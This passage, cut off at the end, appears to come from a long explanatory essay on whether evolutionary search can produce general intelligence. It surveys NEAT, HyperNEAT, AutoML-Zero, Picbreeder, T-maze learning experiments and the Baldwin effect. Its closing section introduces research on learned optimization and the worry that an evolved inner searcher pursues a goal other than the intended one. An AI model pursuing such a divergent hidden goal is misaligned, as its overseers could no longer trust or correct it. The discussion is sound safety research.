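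With 50 inputs there are about 10¹⁵ possible lists, far too many to try one by one. Mutants that follow some other rule hardly help, because the squares of any function's performances against all the parity functions add up to 1. No mutant can therefore have a performance of 0.1 or more against more than 100 of them.

Yet parity is easy to express and easy to learn. Given about 60 random cases and their correct responses, a program can almost always work out the list by solving simple equations. Selection fails because it receives only an overall score. Vitaly Feldman later proved that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense exactly when a learner could learn it using only measurements of how well candidate functions match the ideal.

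Extra rewards can get around the parity result, which assumes that selection depends only on performance at the final task. EQU, the hardest function in the Avida experiment, is a parity function of two bits with the output reversed, and populations evolved it when simpler functions also earned rewards. The theory also requires evolution to succeed on every function in a class, and the functions that matter in practice may be easier than the hardest ones. Nobody has defined a class of functions that captures general intelligence, so the theory doesn't settle whether general intelligence is evolvable. It does show that evolution can fail to find even a very simple solution.

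### Growing networks from small ones

One way to make paths more likely is to begin with a small search space and enlarge it gradually. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), the method behind the maze robots in the novelty search experiments, does this with both the weights and the wiring of neural networks. Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, introduced the method in 2002 and reported that it outperformed the best method with fixed wiring on a difficult control benchmark. It works as follows:

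1. The program starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs, with no hidden neurons in between.
2. Most mutations change weights. Occasionally, a mutation connects two existing neurons or adds a new one. To add a neuron, the program disables a connection and puts two new ones in its place, which run through the new neuron.
3. Every new connection gets a number from a counter that runs throughout the search. Offspring inherit the number along with the connection. This is its historical marking.
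4. When two networks mate, the program lines up the connections that have the same number. It takes the unmatched ones from the fitter parent, or from both if they are equally fit.
5. The program groups similar networks into species. Networks compete mainly within their own species.

The markings make it easier to recombine networks. Suppose one parent has a neuron that responds to food on the left, followed by one that responds to food on the right, and the other parent has them in the opposite order. If the program matched neurons by position, a child could inherit two left detectors and no right one. With the markings, the program can identify connections that have the same origin without analysing what they do.

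Species protect new structure. Adding a neuron usually lowers fitness at first, because the weights around it need adjusting. NEAT measures the distance between two genomes as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W.

D counts the unmatched connections whose numbers fall within the other genome's range, and E counts those that fall outside it. N is the number of connections in the larger genome, W is the average difference between matching weights, and the three constants set the importance of each term. A genome joins the first species in which a randomly chosen member is closer to it than some threshold.

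Members of a species then share their fitness, meaning that each network's score is divided by the number of networks in its species. A network that scores 60 in a species of 30 counts as 2, while one that scores 20 in a species of 5 counts as 4. This gives a newcomer in a small species some generations to improve before its lineage disappears.

Starting with small networks keeps the early search manageable. A network with 13 inputs and 3 outputs has at most 39 direct connections, while one with a layer of 50 hidden neurons in between would have 800. Mutation then adds parts to networks that already function. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* argues that this focuses the search on solutions that are likely to keep their existing abilities.

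Growing a network one connection at a time is slow. A lineage that kept one new connection per generation would need a billion generations to reach a billion connections. It would also have to evolve the same useful circuit separately in each place it was needed.

### Describing patterns instead of connections

An indirect encoding is a genome that describes rules for building a network instead of listing each connection. One common kind uses a small pattern-producing network. To draw a picture, for instance, a program feeds the network each pixel's coordinates, and the network outputs that pixel's colour. Its neurons can use functions such as a repeating sine wave or a symmetrical bell curve, so a single neuron can make a whole picture symmetrical.

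HyperNEAT applies this idea to the wiring of a larger network. The designer gives every neuron a position in space. For each possible connection, the program feeds the positions of both neurons into the pattern-producing network, which outputs the connection's weight. NEAT evolves the pattern-producing network. Two layers of 100 by 100 neurons have 100 million possible connections between them, but the genome that describes those connections might contain only 20 weights.

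Reusing a gene across body parts reduces the number of mutations needed to change them all. Suppose a four-legged robot walks better only if all four legs change in the same way. If each leg has its own gene, four mutations have to occur together, but if all the legs share a gene, one is enough. At the Avida experiment's rate of one in 10,000 for each mutation, sharing the gene makes the change a trillion times as likely per birth.

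Reuse helps only if the problem is regular, meaning that the solution to one part also works for other parts. In *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (2011), Clune, Stanley and colleagues found that HyperNEAT increasingly outperformed direct encodings as problems became more regular. In an earlier test that varied one type of regularity, Clune, Ofria and Pennock found that the indirect encoding had a significant advantage only when that regularity was very high, and that it fell behind on less regular problems.

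If one of the robot's legs is damaged, for example, it needs to move differently from the other three, which is harder to describe with a shared gene. *Improving HybrID* (2018) argues that most real problems are largely regular but have some exceptions. HybrID combines the two kinds of encoding. The search first finds a regular network and then adjusts individual weights.

For general intelligence, indirect encodings seem well suited to describing repeated circuits but poorly suited to describing facts about the world, which follow no simple pattern. An agent could learn such facts during its life if its genome can describe a way of learning.

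### A foraging task with hidden poison

Adding the ability to learn also makes the search space larger, which can hinder the search, as an experiment by Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003) shows in *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses*. They chose a task that seemed to require learning. A simulated robot starts in the centre of a field with eight items around it. In each trial, all the items are of the same visible type, and they are either all food or all poison. The robot can find out which only by eating one. It then receives a pleasure or pain signal for 20 of the 750 time steps, and should keep eating if the signal is pleasure and stop if it is pain.

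Each generation had 500 networks, and each network faced eight trials. Each of the two types of item was food in two trials and poison in two. Fitness was 32 plus the number of food items eaten minus the number of poisonous ones. A robot that ate all 32 food items and tested one item in each of the four poison trials scored 32 + 32 − 4 = 60. Stanley and colleagues counted the task as solved when the best network in the population scored 60 consistently for several generations.

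They used NEAT to evolve two kinds of network, both of which could have feedback connections that let internal activity carry over from one time step to the next. In one kind, the weights stayed fixed during a trial. In the other, each connection followed one of four rules. One left the weight unchanged, and the other three were Hebbian rules, as in Polyworld, each with two evolved settings.

| | Fixed weights | Changeable weights |
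|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | 5 |
| Generations per run | 350 | 500 |
| Runs that found a reliable solution | 5 | 3 |
| Earliest reliable solution | Generation 250 | Generation 350 |

The fastest run with fixed weights took about a million trials (250 generations of 500 networks, eight trials each), while the fastest with changeable weights took 1.4 million.

The typical fixed-weight solution was a trick. The output neuron for turning left had a strong connection to itself, which kept it active once it started. The pain signal switched this neuron off, and the robot then spun until it faced away from the items and drove into a wall, where there was nothing to eat. Most of the rest of the network only made the robot's path to food more accurate. When Stanley and colleagues removed all the hidden neurons, the robot could still do the task, but more slowly.

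The changeable networks relied on learning throughout. In a typical one, 16 connections (22%) changed in opposite directions depending on whether the robot had eaten food or poison. Eight of them did so for both types of item, which suggests that the network represented the difference between food and poison in a general way. This network failed without its hidden neurons.

The format with changeable weights also included every fixed-weight network, because one of its four rules leaves a connection's weight unchanged. The easy solution therefore existed in both conditions, but it was harder to find among the changeable networks. Even a network with only 39 connections has 4³⁹, or about 3 × 10²³, possible assignments of the four rules, and only one keeps every weight fixed. Stanley and colleagues also point out that weights began to change early in evolution. This made the easy solution unreliable,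 because it depended on one connection staying strong, and the search had to use learning instead.

Five runs per condition give only weak evidence about reliability. If the two formats were equally likely to succeed, both failures would fall in the group with changeable weights 22% of the time. The task also requires the network to remember only one bit, whether to keep eating, so a self-sustaining neuron is enough. A robot that had to learn the values of 50 different objects would need much more memory, and changeable weights might be worth the longer search. Stanley and colleagues leave open which tasks would favour changeable weights.

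How hard it is to evolve learning also depends on the encoding. Risi and Stanley note that the search usually has to discover a learning rule separately for every connection, and they argue that these rules, like weights, probably follow regular patterns across a network. A pattern-producing network could describe both rules and weights. This would make learners easier for mutation to find, though selection may still disfavour them.

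### Searching for whole learning algorithms

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested a far more expressive format by evolving complete learning programs from basic mathematics. Each program had a Setup part that prepared the memory, a Predict part that produced an answer, and a Learn part that could change the memory after receiving the correct answer. The 65 available operations were the kind students learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying vectors or taking a sine. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and ready-made machine-learning components.

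Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs were by generating programs at random. In one task, a program had to learn to predict a weighted sum of eight inputs. About one program in 10 million did better than a standard hand-written learner, even though they had limited the search to the operations a solution needed and fixed the length of each part of the program. For slightly harder versions of the task, good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion.

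Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on the first of these tasks, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. When the data came from a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, random search found nothing, while evolution found solutions that depended on the number of tasks. With one task, it produced a program with the right network and weights written in. With 100 tasks, each requiring different weights, it produced a program that learned the weights by gradient descent. Evolution had rediscovered a version of backpropagation with no derivatives built in, although the formula for one of the two layers was only approximate. For this test, the format again included only the operations used in such networks.

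Real and colleagues then removed these restrictions and, starting from nothing, evolved programs to tell apart pairs of image classes, such as two kinds of object in small photographs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program outperformed a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search hadn't used. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on the final test, against 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. It also did better than both on three other sets of images. It added noise to its inputs, adjusted the size of its learning steps and combined the weights from different stages of training, all of which resemble techniques that people had invented.

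The search could also adapt a learning method to the training conditions. When Real and colleagues started from a working network and allowed only 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved learning steps that shrank over time, compared with only 3 of 30 runs when they allowed 100 passes.

An experiment with the full format ran 10,000 processes for five days, or about 137 years of computing on a single processor core. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, a run of that size would test roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs. This was possible only because the training tasks were tiny and the system recognised duplicate programs and dropped poor ones early. The same amount of computing would test far fewer agents if each needed an hour of simulated life before it could be scored.

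Real and colleagues also supplied much of the structure. Their framework ran the training loop, called Learn after each prediction and provided the correct answer. The search therefore had to find a learning method, but it didn't have to discover that learning was useful or what to learn from. The format had no loops or function calls, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. The format also couldn't express some methods that modern networks depend on.

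Some evolved learning programs were less general than they looked because they depended on accidents of their training tasks. For example, a program might calculate its learning rate from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a suitable value on those tasks. It then did badly on new tasks until a person found the line and replaced it.

### Networks that perform alike but mutate differently

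A search can also reach a solution that does not lead to further ones. The evidence comes mostly from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, picked the most interesting ones and received their mutated offspring. A variant of NEAT evolved the pattern-producing network behind each image. Users had no common goal and often began from images that others had published. One lineage eventually produced a picture of a skull.

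*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared the skull's network with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The networks had the same layout of neurons and produced images that looked identical, but they were very different inside. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons contributed features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons produced irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

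Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, as when two unrelated circuits draw the left and right halves of a face. It is entangled because one part affects things that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate. They hypothesize that the usual training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly even in large language models.

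The difference affects evolvability, or how readily mutation yields useful new variants. When Kumar and colleagues changed single weights in the evolved network, the skull opened its mouth or winked. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Two genomes with the same fitness score can therefore have very different prospects for further evolution.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that Picbreeder networks can also relearn part of an image with less damage to the rest. They trained networks on one region, first towards a variant such as an open mouth and then back again. After 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks had the least damage in all four tasks where the variant suited their structure. When the variant was an X painted on one side of the skull, every kind of network did badly.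 Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made the damage worse, which is another case where extra capacity gives a search more ways to go wrong. The four variants were made by changing a weight in the Picbreeder networks themselves, which weakens the comparison. The advantage also appeared with variants made by an image-editing model, though not all of these worked equally well.

None of this shows that evolution produces better networks than gradient descent. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes an experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the same evolutionary algorithm failed to rediscover the Picbreeder skull and butterfly when those images were explicit targets. According to Kumar and colleagues, the networks evolved towards a target were also more bloated than the originals. So the important factor may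 be the route evolution took to each image. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, and later features built on that symmetry.

People also chose those ancestors. People tend to like symmetry, and they could see when an image had potential. Selection in a simulated world has no such foresight, so Picbreeder is better evidence that well-organised networks exist than that simulated natural selection would find them.

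Gradient descent can also do better than the first comparison suggests. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, reducing it from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons produced clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Other ways of pruning to the same size didn't have this effect, and the effect also depended on choosing the right number of layers for each image.

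Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tries to compress the activity of the first, and penalised the first for activity that was hard to compress. With this penalty, a network trained to draw the butterfly developed much more regular internal patterns. Networks learning modular arithmetic often memorise the training examples long before they find the general rule. On one such task, the penalty cut the median number of training steps needed to find the rule about twelvefold.

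The main open question is whether the hypothesis holds for large models, since most of this evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Kumar and colleagues cite language model behaviour that looks fractured, such as GPT-3 adding up pencils and pens correctly but not chickens and ducks. They also report that GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, and they can't say whether its internal structure had become unified or it had seen more examples. The hypothesis is a good reason to test how evolved agents respond to mutation as well as how they score, but it is much weaker as a claim about the limits of large models.

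### The cost of running what a search finds

Even if a search finds a general algorithm, the algorithm may be slow to run, because a format that can express any computation doesn't necessarily express it efficiently. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021; AGI is artificial general intelligence). If an automated search works with a network that mostly multiplies matrices, and a good algorithm needs to sort a list or look things up in a memory, the search has to build those operations out of matrix multiplication. A programmer who understood the algorithm would use the computer's own instructions instead. Byrnes expects the search's version to be many orders of magnitude slower than the programmer's, in addition to the computation the search itself requires.

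Looking up one number in a table of a million shows how large the penalty can be. A computer's memory can fetch the number directly. A network that can only multiply and add might multiply every entry in the table by 0 except the one it wants, which it multiplies by 1, and then add the results. That takes a million multiplications. Modern processors do many multiplications at once, which would reduce the slowdown, but it could still be large. The penalty is much smaller for a table of 100 numbers, which would take at most 100 multiplications.

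How much the whole algorithm slows down depends on how much of its work fits the format badly. If a share p of the work runs s times slower and the rest runs normally, the total time grows by a factor of 1 − p + ps. With s at 1,000, the algorithm runs about 100 times slower if p is 10%, but only about twice as slow if p is 0.1%. Byrnes thinks general intelligence needs several subsystems that do different kinds of calculation, which would make a large p more likely.

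In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader objects that designers can choose a network that suits efficient hardware, and that a search can then learn to use the operations the hardware does well. The reader argues that a chip can include a circuit for each of any two algorithms, so the loss in efficiency need never be more than twofold, and expects a loss of well under tenfold for practically any algorithm that people care about. Byrnes replies that a standard network with feedback seems badly suited to searching through a tree of possible moves, or to storing past experiences and replaying them. He adds that if designers keep improving the network to handle such things, people are inventing the learning algorithm after all.

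*AutoML-Zero* is a partial test, and its results support the commenter. The evolved programs used vector and matrix operations that computers already perform quickly, and the rediscovered version of backpropagation was about as short as one a person might write. A universal format therefore doesn't have to be slow. But Real and colleagues chose those operations knowing what learning algorithms usually need. Nobody knows which operations a general intelligence would need, so a designer could easily leave out an important one.

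The size of the slowdown also matters during the search. If every candidate runs 100 times slower than necessary, the search can evaluate only a hundredth as many candidates with the same compute. Selection can reduce the slowdown by favouring faster programs, as it did in Tierra, but those programs can only make better use of the operations already available. To add a missing operation, someone has to understand what the slow part of the program is doing. Real and colleagues did this kind of analysis for programs a few dozen lines long, and even that took considerable effort.

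## Why fixed behaviour is selected before the ability to learn

Even when a genome format can describe a learner, selection early in a search usually favours agents that behave well from birth. A fixed habit may need only one or two connections, and it raises fitness at once. A learner needs several parts that work together, and it spends some of its life trying actions that turn out badly.

### A maze with two arms

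Suppose an agent makes 100 trips into a T-shaped maze during its life. The food is in the right arm for the first 60 trips and in the left arm for the other 40, and agents can't count trips. A learner has to sense whether it found food, remember which arm it chose, and correctly connect that memory to its next choice. Sensing and remembering use energy worth five pieces of food. All the agents with a memory start by going right.

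| Agent | Food found | Energy cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Always goes left | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Chooses at random | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Remembers, but goes right anyway | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Leaves an arm after finding food, stays after finding none | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Stays after finding food, leaves after finding none | 99 | 5 | 94 |

The complete learner in the last row misses only one piece of food, on the trip just after the food moves. Every half-built learner does worse than the agent that always goes right. Agents with an unused memory leave 55 offspring for every 60 their rivals leave, so after 30 generations the ratio of their numbers to their rivals' has fallen to about 7% of its starting value. Such a lineage has to acquire the missing connection before it dies out, and it may last just one generation if only the top tenth of the population breeds.

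The agent with the worst score has every part a learner needs, and its only fault is that it responds to food the wrong way round. A mutation that reversed this response would make it the best agent in the table, but selection by fitness score would remove it first.

### When learning pays

In the maze, an agent that always goes right misses 40 pieces of food. The learner misses one and uses the equivalent of five more to run its memory. Learning is an advantage when the food missed through habit exceeds the food used by the learning machinery plus the food missed while relearning. If the food moved only after 97 trips, the agent with the habit would score 97 and the learner 94. Even a perfect learner would score lower than the agent with the habit.

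How often the world changes therefore matters a lot. The next table shows the same two agents when the food moves back and forth at regular intervals.

| Food moves | Always goes right | Complete learner, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 95 |
| Every 50 trips | 50 | 94 |
| Every 10 trips | 50 | 86 |
| Every 2 trips | 50 | 46 |
| Every trip | 50 | −4 |

Learning is most useful when the world changes too fast for genes to follow but slowly enough for an agent to use what it has learned. If the food stayed in one arm for hundreds of generations and then moved, the population could evolve from one fixed habit to the other. If the food's position was chosen at random for each life and then stayed the same, no fixed habit could average more than 50.

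In the last row of the table, where the food moves on every trip, an agent that leaves after finding food collects all 100 pieces, although it did worst in the first maze. An agent that alternates between arms without sensing food also collects all 100. A fixed habit can exploit regular change, as networks did in one of the anecdotes about digital evolution, where food and poison strictly alternated. A world therefore favours learning only if it changes in ways that agents can detect but evolution can't encode in their genomes beforehand.

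*Born to Learn* (2017), a review of research on evolving networks that learn, similarly distinguishes constant facts, which a genome can come to hold, from changeable ones, such as the location of food, which it can't. It also describes experiments in which the frequency of change affected what evolved, and concludes that evolution tends to produce the specific kind of learning that matches the changes, which is narrower than a general ability to learn.

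### Evolving learners in real mazes

Researchers have studied this problem in T-mazes because these are about the simplest environments in which learning can help an agent. In *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009) built a version in which they could adjust how deceptive the task was. They argue that when learning improves an agent's fitness only slightly, evolution is likely to settle on fixed rules that exploit the particular maze. Novelty search, which rewards new behaviour regardless of progress towards the goal, did significantly better than selection by fitness.

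In *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) extended the work to several tasks in which agents had to learn from rewards. They found that novelty search discovered behaviours that could lead to learning, while fitness-based search missed them. According to *Born to Learn*, agents with these behaviours often scored lower than brittle agents that behaved effectively but couldn't learn.

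The invented maze suggests how this can happen. The wrong-way learner goes right once, left for the next 60 trips and right for the rest. No fixed agent does this, so a novelty search that compared agents by the arms they visit would reward the learner.

*Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* (2014) found the same pattern for other abilities, using three versions of the T-maze that required communication, memory and learning respectively. In the memory task, an agent received a pair of signals at the start and had to go left after one pair and right after the other three. If all four pairs are equally common, an agent that always goes right is correct 75% of the time without remembering anything. Fitness-based evolution often settled on such simple habits, while novelty search often found the intended abilities.

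These results are good evidence that evolving the ability to learn is deceptive in small tasks, and that a search can overcome this. But a learner would stand out much less in a rich world than in a T-maze, because a rich world has countless ways to be novel without learning.

Selection by fitness does sometimes find learning. *Born to Learn* describes a 2007 foraging experiment by Soltoggio and colleagues in which the rewards varied. Fitness stagnated for about 1,000 generations of 100 agents, then jumped when one network began to use the reward signal to change its own weights. This learning was weak at first, but it gave enough of an advantage for selection to keep improving it. The search needed roughly 100,000 agents to find it, even though the task had very few choices.

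### Making the parts useful by themselves

A designer can also change the world so that part of a learner is useful before the rest exists. Soltoggio and Jones, in *Novelty of Behaviour as a Basis for the Neuro-evolution of Operant Reward Learning*, treated varied behaviour as a precursor of exploration. In their T-maze, the reward at a location shrank if an agent kept visiting it, so agents gained by changing location at random even if they learned nothing. Exploration evolved first, and learning from rewards then evolved earlier than it otherwise did. The designer still has to know which parts the final ability will need, as with the simpler logic functions in Avida.

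Another approach is to give mutation better parts to work with. Neuromodulation adds a signal that controls how much a Hebbian connection changes:

Δw = m · f(x, θ).

Here Δw is the change in the connection's weight, f is a learning rule that depends on neural activity x and evolved settings θ, and m is the modulating signal. When m is zero, the weight stays the same. A network can therefore turn learning on when it finds food and off at other times, which helps protect earlier learning from being overwritten.

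In a 2008 experiment by Soltoggio and colleagues, mutation could add or remove neurons that produced this signal. Networks in T-mazes with moving rewards evolved faster when these neurons were available. In a later phase, mutation could delete the neurons but not add them, yet they remained in the population, which suggests that the networks needed them. However, a 2014 study in Polyworld by Yoder and Yaeger found that neuromodulation could either improve or worsen foraging.

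It may also help if early mistakes do less harm to fitness. The computer scientist John Bullinaria has proposed that learning requires the evolution of long parental protection and late maturity. In the first maze, a protected childhood would mean that the first trips didn't affect fitness, like the 50 unscored episodes in *Big Brains and Changing Environments*. This stops early exploration from lowering fitness, but it doesn't give a partly evolved learner any advantage.

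Some evidence suggests that learning doesn't always start at a disadvantage. *Born to Learn* describes several robotics experiments in which networks with changeable connections evolved faster or performed better than fixed ones, even on tasks that didn't require learning. Changeable connections may have corrected small errors in the weights or helped robots adjust when they moved from a simulator to the real world, but according to the review, the experiments didn't establish the exact reason. In other experiments, including the 2003 foraging study, networks with fixed weights and feedback connections did about as well or better. The disadvantage therefore seems to depend on the task, the genome format, and whether small changes in connections help before the agent can use them to remember anything.

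### How learning can guide evolution

Once agents can learn, learning can make other traits easier to evolve. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a version of this idea, now called the Baldwin effect, in 1896. Offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, but agents whose genomes bring them close to a useful behaviour may be able to learn the rest. Those that do leave more offspring, and later mutations can supply more of the behaviour from birth.

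Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the effect its classic demonstration in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Their agents had 20 switches, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings was any use. Each switch had a gene with three possible forms, which set the switch correctly, set it incorrectly or left it open to learning. In the first generation, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter were incorrect and half were learnable. Each of the 1,000 agents lived for 1,000 trials. On every trial, it set its learnable switches at random, and it stopped when it found the right combination. Its fitness was

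1 + 19n/1,000,

where n was the number of trials left when it succeeded. An agent that never succeeded had a fitness of 1, and one born with the right setting had a fitness of 20.

Without learning, 1,000 random genomes have only about a 0.1% chance of including the right one, and all the wrong ones score the same. With learning, about three of the first 1,000 genomes have no incorrect genes, because 0.75²⁰ is about 0.003. Most such genomes have too many learnable switches to succeed within 1,000 trials, but there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one agent in the first generation succeeds. After that, selection can favour agents with fewer switches left to learn. The table gives the average fitness of an agent whose fixed switches are all correct.

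| Learnable switches | Average guesses needed | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 512 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | none | 20 |

When an agent has ten learnable genes, replacing one with a correct fixed gene raises average fitness from 7.9 to 11.6. Learning guides evolution in this way because a partly correct genome makes the rest easier to find. The same genome would be useless to an agent that couldn't learn.

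At the bottom of the table, learning has the opposite effect and hides genetic differences. An agent with five learnable switches is almost as fit as one born with the complete answer, so selection barely favours the second. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, incorrect genes soon disappeared while many learnable ones remained. Learning would hide even more of the difference if the program measured fitness only after agents had finished learning, because learning faster would then give no advantage.

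The model convincingly shows how learning can help a search, but its agents start with learnable switches, a method for trying settings, and the ability to recognise the right one. A real search has to find these parts first. *Neuroevolution Arena* also cites later research showing that the size of the effect is sensitive to how agents learn and to the shape of the fitness landscape.

A bigger concern for anyone hoping to evolve general intelligence is that instinct can later replace learning. When the right answer never changes, the Baldwin effect favours genomes that contain more of the answer and leave less to learn. *Born to Learn* notes that the resulting agents may fail when the world changes, and that their genomes may have to grow very large to hold all the knowledge, which could make further evolution harder. Hiding has some benefit here because it slows this replacement.

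### Limiting what agents inherit

One way to prevent an evolutionary search from encoding fixed solutions in the genome is to leave connection strengths out of it. Sidney Pontes-Filho and Stefano Nichele proposed such a system in 2019, called Neuroevolution of Artificial General Intelligence (NAGI). Its genome describes a network's neurons and wiring, but the connection strengths start at random in each agent and change during its life. The neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes, and a connection grows stronger or weaker depending on the relative timing of the spikes on either side of it. Because agents can't inherit their parents' connection strengths, each one has to learn its own.

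Pontes-Filho, Olsen and colleagues (2022) tested the system in *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The tasks were to forage for food, imitate logic gates, and balance a pole on a moving cart, in environments that could change. Evolution produced fairly small networks that solved all three. They use "general" in a modest sense. They argue that research should start far below human-level intelligence, and they use these tasks to measure how well a controller adapts when its environment changes. An agent that relearns which response a small world rewards counts as a learner for this search, but success on these tasks is no reason to think it could learn something quite different, such as how to use a tool.

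Randomising the weights doesn't remove all innate knowledge either, because the wiring can still hold some. *Neuroevolution Arena* cites Adam Gaier and David Ha, who showed in 2019 that a network's structure can encode useful tendencies even without trained weights. For example, an agent whose right-hand sensor connects only to its right-hand wheel has a built-in tendency before it learns anything.

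Steven Byrnes argues, in his essay against using evolution as an analogy for building AI, that the more innate knowledge an outer search puts into an agent, the less the agent gains by learning. A small genome limits how much the search can put in. Suppose an agent has to know which objects are edible. Storing the answers takes one bit per object, while a learning rule takes, say, 500 bits however many objects there are. The stored answers are shorter for 100 objects, but for 10,000 they are 20 times as long as the rule, and a 1,000-bit genome could hold only a tenth of them.

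A limit of 1,000 bits therefore leaves room for the learner but not for the full list. Evolution can still start on the list, because each stored answer helps a little, while the first 400 bits of the learning rule may not help at all. An agent that stores 1,000 answers and guesses the rest is right about 55% of the time. So a small genome limits what fixed behaviour can achieve, but a designer still has to find a way for evolution to assemble the learner, and has to allow at least 500 bits for the learner to fit.

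### Supplying the learning rule

The simplest solution is to build in a learning rule and let evolution design the network around it. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, studied this arrangement. In the outer loop, the search over genomes, a version of NEAT evolves the wiring. In the inner loop, which is the learning within each life, connections change at every step. The simplest of the three rules they tried is

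Δw = ηβrxy,

where x and y are the activities of the neurons at the two ends of a connection, r is the reward, and η and β set the size of the change. Connections between active neurons grow stronger after a reward.

Lin and Chen compared this system with plain NEAT on four standard control tasks, using populations of 50 to 300 networks for 500 generations and repeating each setting 30 times. On the easiest task, balancing a pole, every method reached the maximum score. On the other three (landing a spacecraft, hopping on one leg and walking on two), learning significantly improved the best fitness under all three rules, and results varied less from run to run. With 10 million time steps, both evolutionary methods beat standard reinforcement learning at the pole and landing tasks but did worse at hopping and walking.

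They also proved a limit on the system's regret, meaning the reward it misses compared with the best network and weights it could have used throughout. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the regret over T rounds is at most

CDU√T + √(T ln M / 2).

The first term comes from learning the weights and the second from choosing among M network designs. D is the size of the space of weights, U limits the size of each change, and C reflects how well the learning rule tracks real improvement. Since the total grows only with the square root of T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With 100 designs and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 152, or 0.015 per round on a scale from 0 to 1.

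The proof rests on the strong assumptions that the list of designs is finite, that the program receives the score of every design in every round, and that the learning rule changes weights in a direction that reliably reduces the loss. A search for learners would have to discover much of what is assumed here about the learning rule. The standard for comparison is also a network with fixed weights, so in a maze where the food moves, a system could meet it by doing as well as the best fixed habit.

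The experiments provide stronger evidence than the theorem does that a built-in learning rule can help evolution. But each task stayed the same, so the agents were learning facts that a genome could in principle have encoded. Lin and Chen also didn't test whether a network evolved for one task could learn another. They suggest evolving the learning rules themselves as a possible next step.

*Neuroevolution Arena*, by Yuxu Ge and Yifei Cheng, compares three ways of combining inheritance with learning. Its agents are cells on a 100 by 100 grid, each with its own network made up of a perception layer and a decision network. In one condition, both parts evolve by crossover and mutation, and neither changes during a cell's life. In another, the perception layer evolves while the decision network learns from rewards. In the third, both parts learn. Ge and Cheng trained each condition for 50,000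 generations in three runs, with a small network of about 12,500 weights and a wide one of about 41,300. They then took one successful cell's network from each run and used copies of it in contests between populations.

| Condition | Training fitness, small network | Average lifetime in steps, small network | Contests won, small network | Contests won, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts evolve | 150,000 | 29 | 11 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
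| Perception evolves, decisions learn | 335,000 | 67 | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Both parts learn | 299,000 | 63 | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Conditions with learning produced much higher training fitness, but the small networks that had only evolved won the most contests. With the wide network, pure evolution came last, which fits how hard it generally is to improve many weights by mutation. Three runs per condition are too few for a firm ranking. A separate test of recovery after a disaster couldn't distinguish the conditions, because no population regained the required size after losing 97% of its cells.

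Ge and Cheng switched off all learning during the contests, so the results reflect the behaviour that training had left behind, not the ability to adapt. They therefore don't show that instinct beats learning. During training, the program averaged learning updates over many cells, so agents didn't learn only from their own lives. Offspring also inherited averages of some learned weights, which doesn't happen in the Baldwin effect, and started with a random output layer. Ge and Cheng state that they are comparing particular combinations of these features, "rather than pure, isolated optimization algorithms". An experiment on lifetime learning alone would have to keep the inheritance rules the same and switch only the learning on or off.

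### When a search produces an agent that searches

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues ask when a search will produce an agent that itself searches, for instance by considering possible plans and choosing the one that best meets some goal. They worry that such an agent might pursue a different goal from the one it was selected for. Searching isn't the same as learning, since a chess program can search through moves without learning from its games. But both abilities let an agent work out during its life what to do, instead of inheriting fixed behaviour, so similar conditions should favour them.

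One of those conditions is the diversity of the tasks. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model in which the outer search has a fixed amount of effort, P, to spend on an agent that will face N different situations. It can spend an amount x on building an inner search and divide the rest among ready-made responses. The agent's performance in each situation is then

(P − x)/N + f(x),

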